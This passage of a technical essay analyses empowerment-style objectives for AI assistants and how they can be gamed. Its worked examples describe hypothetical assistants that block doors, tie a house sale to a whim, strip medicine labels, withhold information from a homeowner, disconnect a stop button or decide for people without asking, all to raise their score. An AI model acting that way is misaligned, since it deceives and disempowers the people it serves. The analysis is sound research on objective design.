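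An assistant that maximizes empowerment therefore blocks the doors. A person who wants to be in a particular room then gets there with probability 0, instead of probability 1 with the other assistant.

For N rooms, m switches and T steps, the two scores are

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{switches}} = T\log_2(m+1), \qquad \mathfrak{E}_{\text{doors}} = \log_2(NT+1).$$

An extra step multiplies the number of switch histories by m + 1, but it only adds N trajectories to the open-door total. Whenever there are at least N + 1 switches, the switches win at every window length, and the gap grows without limit in both m and T. With four rooms:

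| Steps | 7 switches (bits) | 100 switches (bits) | 4 open doors (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 6.66 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 9.00 | 19.97 | 3.70 |
| 10 | 30.00 | 66.58 | 5.36 |

Counting whole trajectories exaggerates the gap, but the gap remains under Klyubin's 2005 definition, which counts only the final state. After three steps, the person can have flipped any set of up to three switches, which makes 64 settings, or 6 bits. With the doors open, they can end up in five places, or 2.32 bits. The switches still give more empowerment, and the gap still grows without limit as the designer adds switches. Adding steps eventually stops widening it, because seven switches have only 128 settings.

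A person whose goal is equally likely to be any of four rooms can use at most 2 bits of a channel's capacity, since 2 bits are enough to pick out one room. Any capacity beyond that goes unused while they pursue the goal, but an assistant that maximizes capacity gets most of its score from this unused capacity.

### Whether trained assistants would do this

Proposition 2, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues number it, establishes that such worlds exist. It doesn't establish how often an assistant would meet one.

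This failure requires a trade-off, but a mild one is enough. The assistant in the example has to choose between the doors and the switches. If it could leave both working, the person would have 804 possible trajectories, or 9.65 bits, compared with 9 bits when the switches work and the doors stay closed, so it would open the doors too. But opening them adds only 0.65 bits, which a small competing use of the assistant's time could easily outweigh. For example, nine working switches behind closed doors give 9.97 bits, so an assistant that had time either to open the four doors or to install two more switches would install the switches.

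Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also ran simulations on 50,000 random states, but they caution that these can't settle the question of frequency. Every outcome in those simulations is a candidate goal, so none is trivial. The grid experiments with assistants have a similar limitation. Du and colleagues drew the person's goal at random from the grid's cells, so nearly any difference in where the person could go might matter to that person.

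Ruiz-Serra and colleagues hold that their result applies to existing assistants wherever controllable details outnumber candidate goals. This seems right for assistants that maximize capacity but too hasty for the method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which rewards realized influence. If someone heads straight for their room without touching a switch, their realized influence is zero with the doors blocked and 2 bits with them open, so this method would open the doors. But if the person is stuck in the hall and flips switches to pass the time, choosing evenly among the seven switches and waiting gives them 3 bits of influence over the next state, more than they get with the doors open.

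### The score depends on how finely the designer describes the world

The switches score higher because the formula counts every distinguishable state equally, and the designer decides what counts as a state. Suppose one assistant offers a person four different meals, and another offers only soup, in a choice of 16 bowls of slightly different colours. If the state records both the meal and the bowl, the four meals give 2 bits and the soup gives 4. If the state records only the meal, the soup gives 0 bits, although the options themselves have not changed.

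Describing the state in more detail raises empowerment only if the person controls the added detail. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. Suppose a person can keep a room clean or let one speck of dust settle on any of 1,000 tiles. If the speck lands at random, the person has 1 bit of influence however precisely the state records its position, because the position carries no information about their choice. If the person can choose the tile, they can choose among 1,001 outcomes and have 9.97 bits. Empowerment therefore excludes detail that comes from chance, but counts detail the person controls even if nobody cares about it.

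The length of a time step also affects these values. If each step in the hall becomes two half-steps, and the person can flip a switch in each, the switches provide 18 bits instead of 9, while the open doors provide 4.64 instead of 3.70.

The reward guarantee in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* does not apply to the hall example, because it assumes that every state is equally likely to matter to the person. The four rooms and the hall, each with 128 switch settings, make 640 states. Under this assumption, being in the hall with switch 6 up is as likely to matter as being in room 2 with every switch down. The switches would help a person for whom this was true.

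### Counting only chosen features

The simplest fix is to omit outcomes that don't matter to the person from the state description. Without the switches, an assistant that blocks the doors scores 0 bits, because the person is in the hall whatever they do, while leaving the doors open still scores 3.70 bits.

Designers already limit which outcomes they measure. The state of Du and colleagues' lunar lander includes its position, velocity, tilt, rate of turn and contact with the ground, but their variance bonus uses only its final position.

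The designer makes this decision before the assistant meets anyone. The method is goal-free in the sense that the assistant doesn't have to guess what a particular person wants. But the list of features is a guess about what people in general want, and it can be wrong in two ways.

If the list of outcomes is too short, the assistant has no reason to protect the ones it leaves out. Suppose switch 3 works the light in the hall, where the person likes to read. If the list leaves out the switches, the assistant is not penalized for cutting the wire.

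A list can also contain the right feature in too much detail. Temperature matters to people, so it belongs on the list. But a thermostat that runs from 18 to 24 degrees in steps of a hundredth of a degree has 601 settings, or 9.23 bits. An assistant that must choose between providing this thermostat and opening the four doors for a single step will therefore provide the thermostat.

### Merging states that nobody distinguishes

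A designer who doesn't want to write a list could look for a rule that merges states automatically. The original definition of empowerment already includes one. It counts only influence that the person can perceive, so it treats two states they cannot tell apart as one. This rule depends on the person's senses, not their goals. It excludes influence over dust too fine to see, but the switches are visible, so they still count for 9 bits.

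Merging outcomes that a person perceives as the same also discards some differences that matter a great deal. For example, carbon monoxide has no smell, so a person's ability to keep it out of their house adds nothing to their score if the horizon is too short for symptoms to appear.

Another rule merges states that differ only in things the person can't influence. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, study agents that teach themselves distinct behaviours by maximizing empowerment, and ask what the agents' learned summaries of the state retain. They separate what an agent can control, such as its position, from background conditions that affect its control, such as wind, and from pure noise. They prove that an agent can reach maximum empowerment without reacting to the noise. If its policy and summary are also as simple as possible,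 the summary omits the noise, provided the noise can pass from any of its values to any other. In three simulated environments with added noise, the learned summaries varied roughly a thousand times more with the real features than with the noise.

This method uses no reward or goal, which is an advantage. But the switches are under the person's control, so the merging preserves them. Bastankhah and colleagues prove this for worlds whose relevant part is deterministic and where, for any two states, there is some starting state from which the agent could reach either in n steps. In these worlds, the part of the summary that describes outcomes gives every such state its own representation.

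When the doors are blocked, the switches meet these conditions if the window is at least four steps long. Any two settings differ in at most seven switches, so some setting is within four flips of both, and the person can wait during any spare steps. All 128 settings therefore stay distinct. This suits a robot that may later receive any task, which is what the method is for, but it doesn't help an assistant decide that the switches are unimportant.

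*Bisimulation* does merge states that differ only in trivial ways. It treats two states as one if they give the same reward and each action leads from both to equivalent states with the same probabilities. Suppose the doors are open and the person wants to be in room 2. Bisimulation then merges all the switch settings, since they make no difference to the reward. It also merges rooms 1, 3 and 4, because a person in any of them will never get the reward. Only three states remain: the hall, room 2 and the wrong rooms. Bastankhah and colleagues criticize reward-based merging because it can drop features that another reward would depend on. Bisimulation also requires knowing the reward, and an assistant that knew the reward wouldn't need empowerment.

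A designer can avoid merging too many states by keeping two states separate whenever they differ for any goal the person might hold. This gives the five states anyone would want, the hall and the four rooms. But it requires a list of the goals the person might hold, called a goal family, and empowerment was supposed to have the advantage of not needing one.

An assistant still needs less information to know which differences matter to people than to know which outcomes they prefer. Two people who argue over the thermostat agree that warm and cold are different. An assistant could learn which differences matter by watching what people notice, complain about or pay for, without working out which outcome this person wants today. But it would be inferring something about people's values, and it could be wrong. For example, most people treat ordinary and gluten-free bread as interchangeable. An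 assistant that therefore treated them as the same outcome would measure no loss of influence when it threw out the only loaf that someone with coeliac disease could eat.

### Weighting outcomes by distance

Merging treats two outcomes as either the same or different. Another approach weighs how different they are, which mutual information does not do. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) addresses this problem in *skill discovery*, where a robot learns a repertoire of behaviours without any reward. Many methods maximize the mutual information between the robot's choice of skill, Z, and the states S it reaches. Robots trained this way often learn simple, static behaviours. An observer can tell two slightly different poses apart perfectly, so the robot gains nothing by making them more different.

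METRA replaces mutual information with the *Wasserstein distance* between the actual joint distribution of skills and states and the one that would hold if the two were independent. This is the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other:

$$I_{\mathcal W}(S;Z) = \mathcal W\big(p(s,z),\; p(s)\,p(z)\big).$$

This requires a distance between states, and Park and colleagues use *temporal distance*, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. In practice, they learn a map φ that assigns each state a point, with states one step apart placed at most 1 unit from each other. The robot earns a reward for travelling as far as it can on this map in the direction its current skill specifies.

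In a comparison with 11 earlier methods in five simulated robot environments, only METRA learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid around in varied ways from camera images.

Distance weighting would fix the soup example if it were applied to assistance. If a person can swap any bowl for any other in one step, 16 bowls are no further apart than two, so adding more bowls barely raises the score. Distance weighting would not fix the switch example. Suppose the person in the hall has two skills that point in opposite directions, one that flips switches 1, 2 and 3 and another that flips 4, 5 and 6. Each skill takes the person three steps from where they started, so the score is 3. With the doors open, the person can make only one move, into a room, so the score is at most 1.

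If the rooms were fifty steps away and the window were long enough to reach them, the doors would rank above the switches, because seven switches can take a person at most seven steps from the start. The ranking therefore depends on the length of the walk, which has little to do with how much the person wants to make it. By this measure, someone who spends an afternoon sorting books by colour travels further than someone who signs a will.

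The map handles irreversible events especially poorly. When getting from one state to another takes longer in one direction than the other, the map can place them no further apart than the shorter time. Smashing a vase takes one step and nobody can undo it, so the intact and smashed states are at most 1 apart. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too restrictive in worlds where many changes are hard to reverse, and suggest a distance that depends on direction. But with such a distance, unrepairable damage could be infinitely far from repair, and the designer would have to decide how much that should count.

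It is also unclear how much of METRA's success comes from distance. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) shows that METRA limits the average squared size of a step on its map, though the theory requires a limit on every step. It also shows that METRA's method of learning the map approximates a standard way of maximizing mutual information. METRA's reward for the robot amounts to mutual information plus a bonus for exploration. The paper's simpler method, built on mutual information, performed about as well as METRA on six control tasks. Neither this paper nor METRA's tested an assistant, so the case for distance weighting in assistance rests on the analogy with robots, but that analogy is weaker than METRA's results alone would suggest.

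Park and colleagues call the choice of distance critical because it determines which behaviours a robot prioritises learning. Temporal distance is based on how the world works, so the method needs no goals, but for the same reason it can't reflect that a person's will matters more to them than their bookshelf. A distance that reflected this would have to be based on people's judgements about importance.

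### Whether any description is neutral

An assistant that protects only meaningful choices needs some view of which choices are meaningful, and that is already a view about what is good for people. This is awkward for anyone who chose empowerment to avoid building values into an assistant.

Using the unmodified formula is also a judgment about how much outcomes matter, because it gives the position of a switch the same importance as access to a room. Very few people would accept that judgment. The designer can make the judgment deliberately or let it follow from how they happened to write down the state.

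The argument does not show that every description is equally partisan. A designer can decide that differences in where people live and what work they do are worth preserving without deciding where anyone should live or what work they should do. People who disagree about much else could accept the same list of differences. Some items will still be contentious. For example, counting religion as one of a person's options favours no particular faith, but it takes sides against those who think that leaving a faith should not be an option.

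The person could draw up the list instead, so that the designer doesn't impose one. But people find it hard to say in advance which differences will matter to them, and the assistant would again have to understand what they tell it. Explaining "meaningful" to a robot is no easier than explaining "harm", the word Salge and Polani hoped to avoid.

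## Arbitrary and unpredictable choices counted as influence

Even if a designer lists only outcomes that matter to the person, the list doesn't specify which of the person's actions bring those outcomes about. An assistant could make the sale of a house depend on the owner's signature or on some absent-minded habit of theirs. The owner's capacity can be the same either way, but their realized influence can be much higher with the habit.

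### What a person could do and what they do

Realized influence, unlike capacity, depends on how the person actually chooses. Capdepuy drew this distinction and called realized influence *actualized empowerment*. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a hiker, who climbs to the summit, where many trails begin, and stays there if seeking capacity, but walks down by different trails on different occasions if seeking realized influence.

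Capacity is easy to confuse with influence under people's actual behaviour. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the bystander study, defines a person's influence under everyone's actual behaviour. It then describes two agents locked in separate rooms and says the one with a key has more influence, even if that agent never chooses to leave. This is true of capacity, but under the paper's own definition, a key that its owner never uses adds no influence.

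Methods that learn from behaviour estimate realized influence. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this *on-policy empowerment* and treats it as a lower bound on capacity. The gap between realized influence and capacity is harmless for a robot training itself, because the robot can close it by varying its own behaviour. In assistance the behaviour is the person's, so an assistant can close the gap only by changing how the person acts.

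### Settled choices score low

Because mutual information is symmetric, it also equals the uncertainty about the action minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing the outcome:

$$I(A;S^+\mid s) = H(A\mid s) - H(A\mid S^+, s) \;\le\; H(A\mid s).$$

The subtracted term is never negative, so a person's realized influence in state s cannot exceed the entropy of their action there. If an observer already knows what the person will do, they learn nothing about the action from the result, and the realized influence is zero.

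The table gives the realized influence of someone using a control with two settings, first when the control always works and then when it does the opposite one time in ten.

| Share of occasions on which the person makes their usual choice | Working control (bits) | Faulty control (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.003 |

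Repairing the control adds 0.47 bits of measured influence if the person picks at random, but only about 0.06 bits if their mind is 99% made up, so the assistant has little reason to repair it in the second case. Taking the decision away from that person altogether reduces their measured influence by only 0.08 bits, and the assistant could gain more than that from many other uses of its time.

The bound can be zero for sensible reactions. Suppose a worker stops a machine whenever a colleague's sleeve gets caught in it, and only then. Anyone who can see the sleeve can predict with certainty what the worker will do, so the entropy of the worker's action is zero whether or not the sleeve is caught. The stop button therefore contributes nothing to realized influence, even though its capacity is 1 bit, and an assistant could disconnect it without lowering the score.

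Over several steps, directed information cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties about each action given everything that came before it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the actions of someone who pursues a goal in a fixed way therefore generate no directed information once the goal is given. They call maximizing directed information and pursuing a goal "opposite activities" because the first requires randomness, which a competent person pursuing a goal tends to avoid.

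### A house and a staircase

An invented example shows how lopsided the scores can be. A homeowner is about to decide whether to sell her house. She has thought about it carefully, and there is a 99% chance that she will decide to keep it. She also climbs the stairs every morning, starting with her left foot half the time, and never notices which foot it was. The assistant that handles her paperwork can base the sale either on her decision or on which foot she started with that morning, with left meaning "sell". Nothing else about the morning has a lasting effect.

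| What the sale depends on | Capacity (bits) | Realized influence (bits) | Chance that she gets what she decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her decision | 1 | 0.08 | 100% |
| Her first foot on the stairs | 1 | 1.00 | 50% |

Realized influence is about twelve times higher when the sale depends on the stairs. Capacity is the same in both cases, since she always has one action that sells the house and another that keeps it. An assistant that maximizes capacity therefore has no reason to prefer either arrangement, and a trivial difference could decide which one it picks. If the paperwork is lost one time in a thousand and the sensor on the stairs never fails, the assistant will make the sale depend on the stairs.

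The high realized score also depends on her not knowing that starting with her left foot sells the house. If she finds out, she will start with her right foot unless she wants to sell, and the score will drop to 0.08 bits. An assistant that maximizes realized influence therefore loses 0.92 bits by telling her.

### Two ways to raise the score

An assistant can raise realized influence by tying outcomes to a person's whims, as it does with the stairs. The more arbitrary options there are, the better this works. If the homeowner picks one of 16 mugs at random each morning, the assistant can tie 4 bits' worth of outcomes in her life to which mug she picks.

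The assistant can also make the person less predictable without changing the controls. Suppose someone keeps two medicines in the bathroom and takes the right one 99% of the time by reading the labels. If the assistant removes the labels, the person has to guess, and their realized influence over which medicine they take rises from 0.08 bits to 1. Interrupting people, withholding information and hurrying them could also raise their realized influence, provided their erratic actions still affect what happens.

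An assistant can even lower the score by preventing mistakes. If the 1% of times someone departs from their usual choice are all mistakes, the whole 0.08 bits comes from mistakes. An assistant that caught them, for instance by asking for confirmation, would bring the score to zero.

I know of no experiment in which a trained assistant acted on these incentives, and there is some evidence that they don't always keep an assistant from helping. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, assistants trained on realized influence raised the simulated cook's reward in all three kitchens. But those assistants could do little except move around and carry ingredients and dishes, so they had few chances to make outcomes depend on whims or to confuse anyone. The incentives matter more for an assistant that controls what a person sees or what their actions lead to.

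### Whether the exact definition prevents this

Myers and colleagues condition their score on the current state, so it doesn't rise when an action merely reflects circumstances that would have led to the same future anyway. But the current state doesn't determine which foot goes first on the stairs, so that choice still scores a full bit. Considered choices, by contrast, often follow from the circumstances, and conditioning on those circumstances lowers their score, which is why the worker's stop button scores zero.

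For their theorem, Myers and colleagues condition on the whole history of states and past actions. Whims that follow a pattern, such as starting with alternate feet on alternate days, then no longer count as influence. Choosing a foot at random still counts as 1 bit, while lasting preferences count for even less than before. Someone who always goes to the same one of four rooms may have 2 bits of influence on the first day, when nobody knows which room they like, but zero on later days, when their past choices make the room predictable.

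Measured influence also depends on what the state records. Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever it rains, which is half the time. If the state includes the weather, their choice has no entropy. If it doesn't, the same behaviour looks random and can score a full bit. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might exploit the objective. Leaving out information such as the weather is one way it could do so.

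The theorem also assumes that the person is noisily rational, with choices that depend on what each action would lead to given the assistant's behaviour. Such a homeowner would know about the stairs and step accordingly. Both arrangements would then score 0.08 bits, and the assistant would gain nothing from using the stairs. The assumption removes the incentive to tie outcomes to whims, but only by supposing that people always understand how the assistant has arranged things.

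Modelling the person as noisily rational doesn't remove the incentive to make them less predictable, because a noisily rational person chooses at random between options they value equally. Suppose someone with a reliability, β, of 10 is choosing between a good meal worth 0.8 to them and a bad one worth 0.2. They pick the good meal 99.75% of the time, which gives a score of 0.025 bits. If the assistant replaces the good meal with a different bad one, also worth 0.2, they choose at random and the score rises fortyfold to 1 bit, even though they now eat a worse meal.

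The theorem avoids this problem because it concerns γ close to 1, where an action counts only for what it indicates about the person's goal. A coin flip between two equally bad meals indicates nothing about that goal. The trained assistants used γ = 0.9, where an arbitrary choice with lasting effects counts fully as influence. The theorem therefore gives little assurance that an assistant trained in the usual way will avoid the problem.

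### Writing the predictable part

An assistant can also use the entropy bound in a more benign way by taking over the actions with the least entropy and leaving the rest to the person. Ellis, Myers and colleagues do this for programming in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their method, Empower, trains a language model to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer's next words become uncertain. They reason that predictable text carries little information about the future, so a person typing it exercises little influence.

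Empower chooses its training examples as follows.

1. Take a finished program and cut it at some point. The text before the cut is what the programmer has written so far.
2. Have an untrained language model estimate how probable the actual continuation is, given only the text before the cut.
3. Find the longest stretch of the continuation that is still probable enough:

$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\}.$$

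4. Train the assistant to suggest that stretch.

Here ℓ is the text, n is the position of the cut, $\hat\pi$ is the language model's probability, and η is a threshold in bits. The condition requires the whole stretch to have a probability above $2^{-\eta}$. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. The running product is 0.95, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.24. With η = 0.32, the product must stay above 0.80, so the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer. With η = 4, it only has to stay above 0.06, so the assistant writes all four.

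The algorithm is only loosely connected to influence. Ellis and colleagues start from realized influence with γ = 0, replace it with its upper bound, the entropy of the programmer's next word, and then estimate that entropy from a single sample. Low entropy guarantees low influence, but a high-entropy choice can still be unimportant. The single sample can also mislead, because a typo with a probability of one in a thousand registers as about 10 bits of surprise even where the next word is almost certain.

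### How well Empower works

Ellis and colleagues trained the assistants on 4,138 questions from Codeforces, a programming competition site, each with one attempted solution written by a language model. They first tested the assistants with language models simulating programmers. In each round, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and then added a few words of its own. They report that Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline trained to predict a fixed length of text.

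That baseline was weak, because training the assistant on fixed lengths of text often made it worse than no training. This accounts for part of the 192%. In one set of runs, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the assistant, the programmer solved 28% of the problems with Empower, 10% with the baseline, and 17% with the same assistant before any training. With Qwen3-8B, the programmer solved 22% with Empower and 20% with an untrained assistant limited to short suggestions. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* leaves out the 192% figure and keeps the results of the study with people.

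In that study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Empower and the other was the untrained model, with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Gave more relevant suggestions | 61% | 39% |
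| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference for Empower and its 31% higher acceptance rate were statistically significant (p = 0.015 and p = 0.0002), but the difference in relevance was not (p = 0.24). People accepted about 17 suggestions each from Empower and about 21 from the other assistant, so they preferred the assistant from which they accepted fewer suggestions. They also deleted less of Empower's text, though its suggestions were only about half as long.

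The results are good evidence that programmers like an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner. They are weaker evidence for the idea about influence, because the study didn't include a third assistant that was equally brief but chose its stopping points another way, and it didn't measure how much influence participants had over their programs.

### A variable name and a design decision

Empower's premise is that the person should decide the unpredictable parts of a program. Suppose a programmer is naming a variable that holds a running sum. The names *total*, *sum*, *result*, *acc* and *s* are equally likely, so each has a probability of 0.2, or 2.32 bits of surprise. Later the program converts a folder of photographs and has to either keep or delete the originals. 95% of similar programs keep them, so the code that keeps them has 0.07 bits of surprise.

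With η = 0.32, the assistant leaves the name to the programmer and writes the code that keeps the originals. The name hardly matters, but the choice to keep or delete the originals could lose somebody's photographs or fill a disk that the programmer wanted to clear. With η = 4, the setting used in the study with people, the assistant makes both choices. The conference version's lay summary describes the training text as what the assistant "is confident every human would write", but at η = 4 the formula admits text with a probability of only about one in sixteen.

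The premise is still right fairly often. The language model that estimates the probabilities isn't given the problem the programmer is solving, so much of what it can't predict is what the programmer contributes, such as the choice of algorithm. The code that follows from that choice is easier to predict. Names are a minor exception, since typing one takes only a second or two.

Mistakes also do little harm here, because programmers can ignore suggestions, and in practice they ignored more than nine in ten. Empower also avoids the incentives described above. It learns from a fixed collection of text, so it can't improve its training score by confusing anyone or by tying outcomes to arbitrary choices.

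The risk grows once the assistant acts instead of suggesting. Ellis and colleagues look ahead to assistants that act for a person when they infer that the person would predictably take the same action. The homeowner's decision to keep her house is 99% predictable, so by this rule an assistant could make it without asking her. It would usually be right, but in the one year in a hundred when she decided to sell, it would overrule her.

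### Fixing the distribution of actions

One repair is to measure influence under a fixed distribution of actions instead of the person's own. Ji and colleagues do something similar for an agent that learns a set of skills. They measure its realized influence with every skill equally likely, and prove that this loses no generality because the agent can assign any behaviour to any skill. An assistant using this repair would score how much influence someone would have if they pressed every button equally often. The random simulated futures in AvE and in the bystander experiments come close to this.

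An assistant scored this way gains nothing by removing labels or keeping people ignorant, because its score no longer depends on what the person actually does. But the assistant is still indifferent between the decision and the stairs, which both get 1 bit.

The repair also makes the score depend on how many keys have the same effect. Suppose a machine has a keyboard with 100 keys, where one key stops the machine and the rest do nothing. Random key presses give 0.08 bits. The assistant can raise this to 1 bit by making 50 of the keys stop the machine, so that anyone who leans on the keyboard is likely to shut it down. Capacity is 1 bit in both cases, so a capacity maximizer would have no reason to make the change.

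A score based on random actions also ignores skill. Someone typing eight random letters has about one chance in 209 billion of matching a given password, so locking people out of their accounts would barely change the score. A designer could replace random actions with the average behaviour of many people, which includes skilled actions, but choices that nearly everyone makes the same way would again score low.

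### Discounting slips

Another repair treats randomness as a sign that something is wrong. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a method by Siddharth Reddy, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan for learning an interface between a person and a machine. It assumes that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface, and so it adds the information that the situation provides about the command:

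$$I(A;S'\mid S) + I(S;A).$$

The added term is high when a person's commands depend on the situation, and zero when they are random. If the control works perfectly, so that the command can be inferred from the next state, the first term equals H(A | S). The added term is H(A) − H(A | S), so the total is H(A), the entropy of the person's actions across all situations.

In the medicine example, suppose the two medicines swap places at random and the person needs the same one every time. With labels, whether they choose left or right depends on where the labels are, and the two terms are 0.08 and 0.92 bits. Without labels, the terms are 1 and 0 bits. Both totals are 1 bit, so the assistant no longer gains by removing the labels.

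But it doesn't lose anything either, and the repair doesn't help the homeowner. Her decision to keep the house hardly varies, so the total is still 0.08 bits when the sale depends on her decision and 1 bit when it depends on her foot. Giving the added term more weight would make the assistant prefer labelled bottles. It would also make the assistant discourage experimentation, since someone trying an unfamiliar recipe can act as erratically as someone who can't read the controls.

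## Measuring how much outcomes reveal a person's goals

The homeowner's decision to sell depends on what she wants, unlike which foot she starts with on the stairs. Capacity and realized influence don't reflect this difference because both measure information about her actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead study what they call *goal revelation*, which measures information about her goal.

### What an observer could learn

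Imagine an observer who sees everything that happens to a person over some period but doesn't know what the person wants. The observer starts with a goal family, a list of N goals that the person might hold, and treats them as equally likely. Their uncertainty is therefore log₂ N bits. Goal revelation is how much of it disappears, on average, once they have watched:

$$\mathrm{Rev}(s) = H(G\mid s) - H(G\mid \xi, s) = I(G;\xi\mid s),$$

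where G is the goal, ξ is the trajectory and s is the starting state. It can't exceed log₂ N. In the hall with four rooms it is at most 2 bits, however many switches there are. With the doors open it reaches 2 bits. With the doors blocked it is zero, because a person who keeps heading for a blocked room leaves the switches alone, and the observer sees the same thing whichever room they wanted.

The goals get equal probabilities because the observer doesn't know which one the person holds, not because the person often changes their mind. The calculation covers what the person would do under each goal and what would follow. A settled preference therefore doesn't lower the score, though it does lower realized influence. The homeowner is 99% certain to keep her house, but she would act differently if she wanted to sell, so an arrangement that follows her decision scores a full bit. An arrangement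 that depends on how she steps on the stairs scores zero, because she climbs them in the same haphazard way whatever she wants. If the assistant tells her about the stairs, she will start to step deliberately, and goal revelation will rise from 0 to 1 bit while realized influence falls.

Unlike empowerment, goal revelation requires someone to supply a goal family and a model of how the person would pursue each goal in it. The assistant still doesn't have to work out which goal the person holds.

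### Between attainment and empowerment

The main theorem of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues puts goal revelation in order with three other quantities:

$$B(s)\;\le\; I(G;\xi\mid s)\;\le\; I(A\to\xi\mid s)\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}(s).$$

B(s) is a lower bound computed from individual power, a score that *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) builds from the person's chances of attaining each goal. In the hall with open doors and three steps, B(s), goal revelation and the directed information that the person generates by pursuing their goals are each 2 bits, while empowerment is 3.70 bits. With the doors blocked and the seven switches working, the first three are 0 and empowerment is 9 bits.

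Empowerment is at least as large as the directed information because empowerment is a maximum over every way the person could act, including their actual behaviour averaged over the goals they might hold.

Directed information is at least as large as goal revelation because a goal can affect the world only through what the person does. The usual theorem for such cases is the data-processing inequality, under which passing a message through another step cannot add information. But the theorem requires that outcomes give no further information about the goal once you know the actions, and this fails when people react to what they see. For example, a coin flip decides whether a lamp is on, and a person presses a button that does nothing if the lamp is in the state they want. The lamp alone carries no information about their goal, but an observer who knows that they pressed the button and sees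 that the lamp is on can conclude that they wanted it on. Massey's directed information avoids this problem because it counts only what the actions contribute to later states.

The floor comes from a guessing argument. Let the observer guess the goal by looking at which goal on the list came true. If the person attains whatever they pursue 90% of the time, this guess is right at least 90% of the time. *Fano's inequality*, a standard result in information theory, then limits how uncertain the observer can still be, since someone who is nearly always right can't be very unsure. If the guess is wrong with probability e, goal revelation is at least

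$$\log_2 N - h(e) - e\log_2(N-1),$$

where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. With four rooms, the floor is 1.37 bits if the person reaches the room they want 90% of the time, and 0.21 bits if they reach it half the time. At 25%, which is what blind guessing achieves, it is zero. Higher individual power gives a higher floor, which reaches log₂ N when the person can attain every goal with certainty.

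The argument requires mutually exclusive goals, because otherwise the observer's guess would be ambiguous. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ensure this by counting only the first goal reached, so someone who passes through room 1 on the way to room 3 counts as having failed to reach room 3. This rule is a device for the proof, and it makes the floor lower than it needs to be.

### The part of influence that goals do not explain

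The proof also shows exactly how much realized influence exceeds goal revelation:

$$I(A\to\xi\mid s) = I(G;\xi\mid s) + I(A\to\xi\mid G,s).$$

The last term is the directed information that remains once the goal is known. It includes slips, whims, experiments and anything else in the person's actions that affects the world but doesn't come from a goal on the list.

The table splits realized influence into these two parts for the house and for the two medicines, assuming the two possible goals in each case are equally likely. With labels on the bottles, the person takes the medicine they want 99% of the time.

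| Arrangement | Realized influence (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Not explained by the goal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale depends on her decision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Sale depends on her first foot | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Medicines with labels | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Medicines without labels | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Realized influence is the same in all four rows. The objective in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* contains no goal, so it rewards the part of that influence explained by the person's goal and the unexplained part equally. An assistant that maximizes goal revelation gains nothing from the unexplained part. It would make the sale follow the homeowner's decision and leave the labels on the bottles. This is an improvement, and the assistant doesn't need to know what the homeowner wants or which medicine the person needs.

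Measuring how much outcomes reveal a person's goals can leave out exploration, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues list among the sources of unexplained influence. Someone who improvises at the piano, or cooks an unfamiliar dish to see how it turns out, may have no goal that a designer would think to list. The measure then gives their choices no value, and the assistant could take away the piano without lowering its score.

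Goal revelation can fall short of its maximum in two ways. Without labels, both goals lead to the same random pick, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call *aliasing*. With blocked doors, the four goals lead to four different attempts with the same result, which they call *ambiguity*. The observer's remaining uncertainty about the goal is exactly the sum of aliasing and ambiguity. Aliasing limits the score however well the world responds. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, for example, outcomes can reveal at most 1 bit. An assistant can therefore raise the score in two desirable ways, by making controls respond or by helping the person see which control serves which goal.

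### Controls that do the wrong thing

But the score also rises when outcomes reveal a goal that the person never attains. Suppose the assistant keeps all four doors blocked and puts a notepad in the hall, where the person writes down which room they want to be in. If the state includes the notepad, the observer learns the goal exactly, and the score is 2 bits, the same as with the doors open, even if nobody acts on the note.

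Rewired controls are a more general case. Suppose a person uses a device with two commands, each meant to produce a different result. Each command works 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that looks the same for both. Somebody then swaps the wires, so that each command produces the other's result, and the person keeps using the device as before.

| Device | Goal revelation (bits) | Chance of attaining each goal | Floor B(s) (bits) |
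|---|---|---|---|
| Wired correctly | 0.9 | 90% | 0.53 |
| Wires swapped | 0.9 | 0% | 0 |

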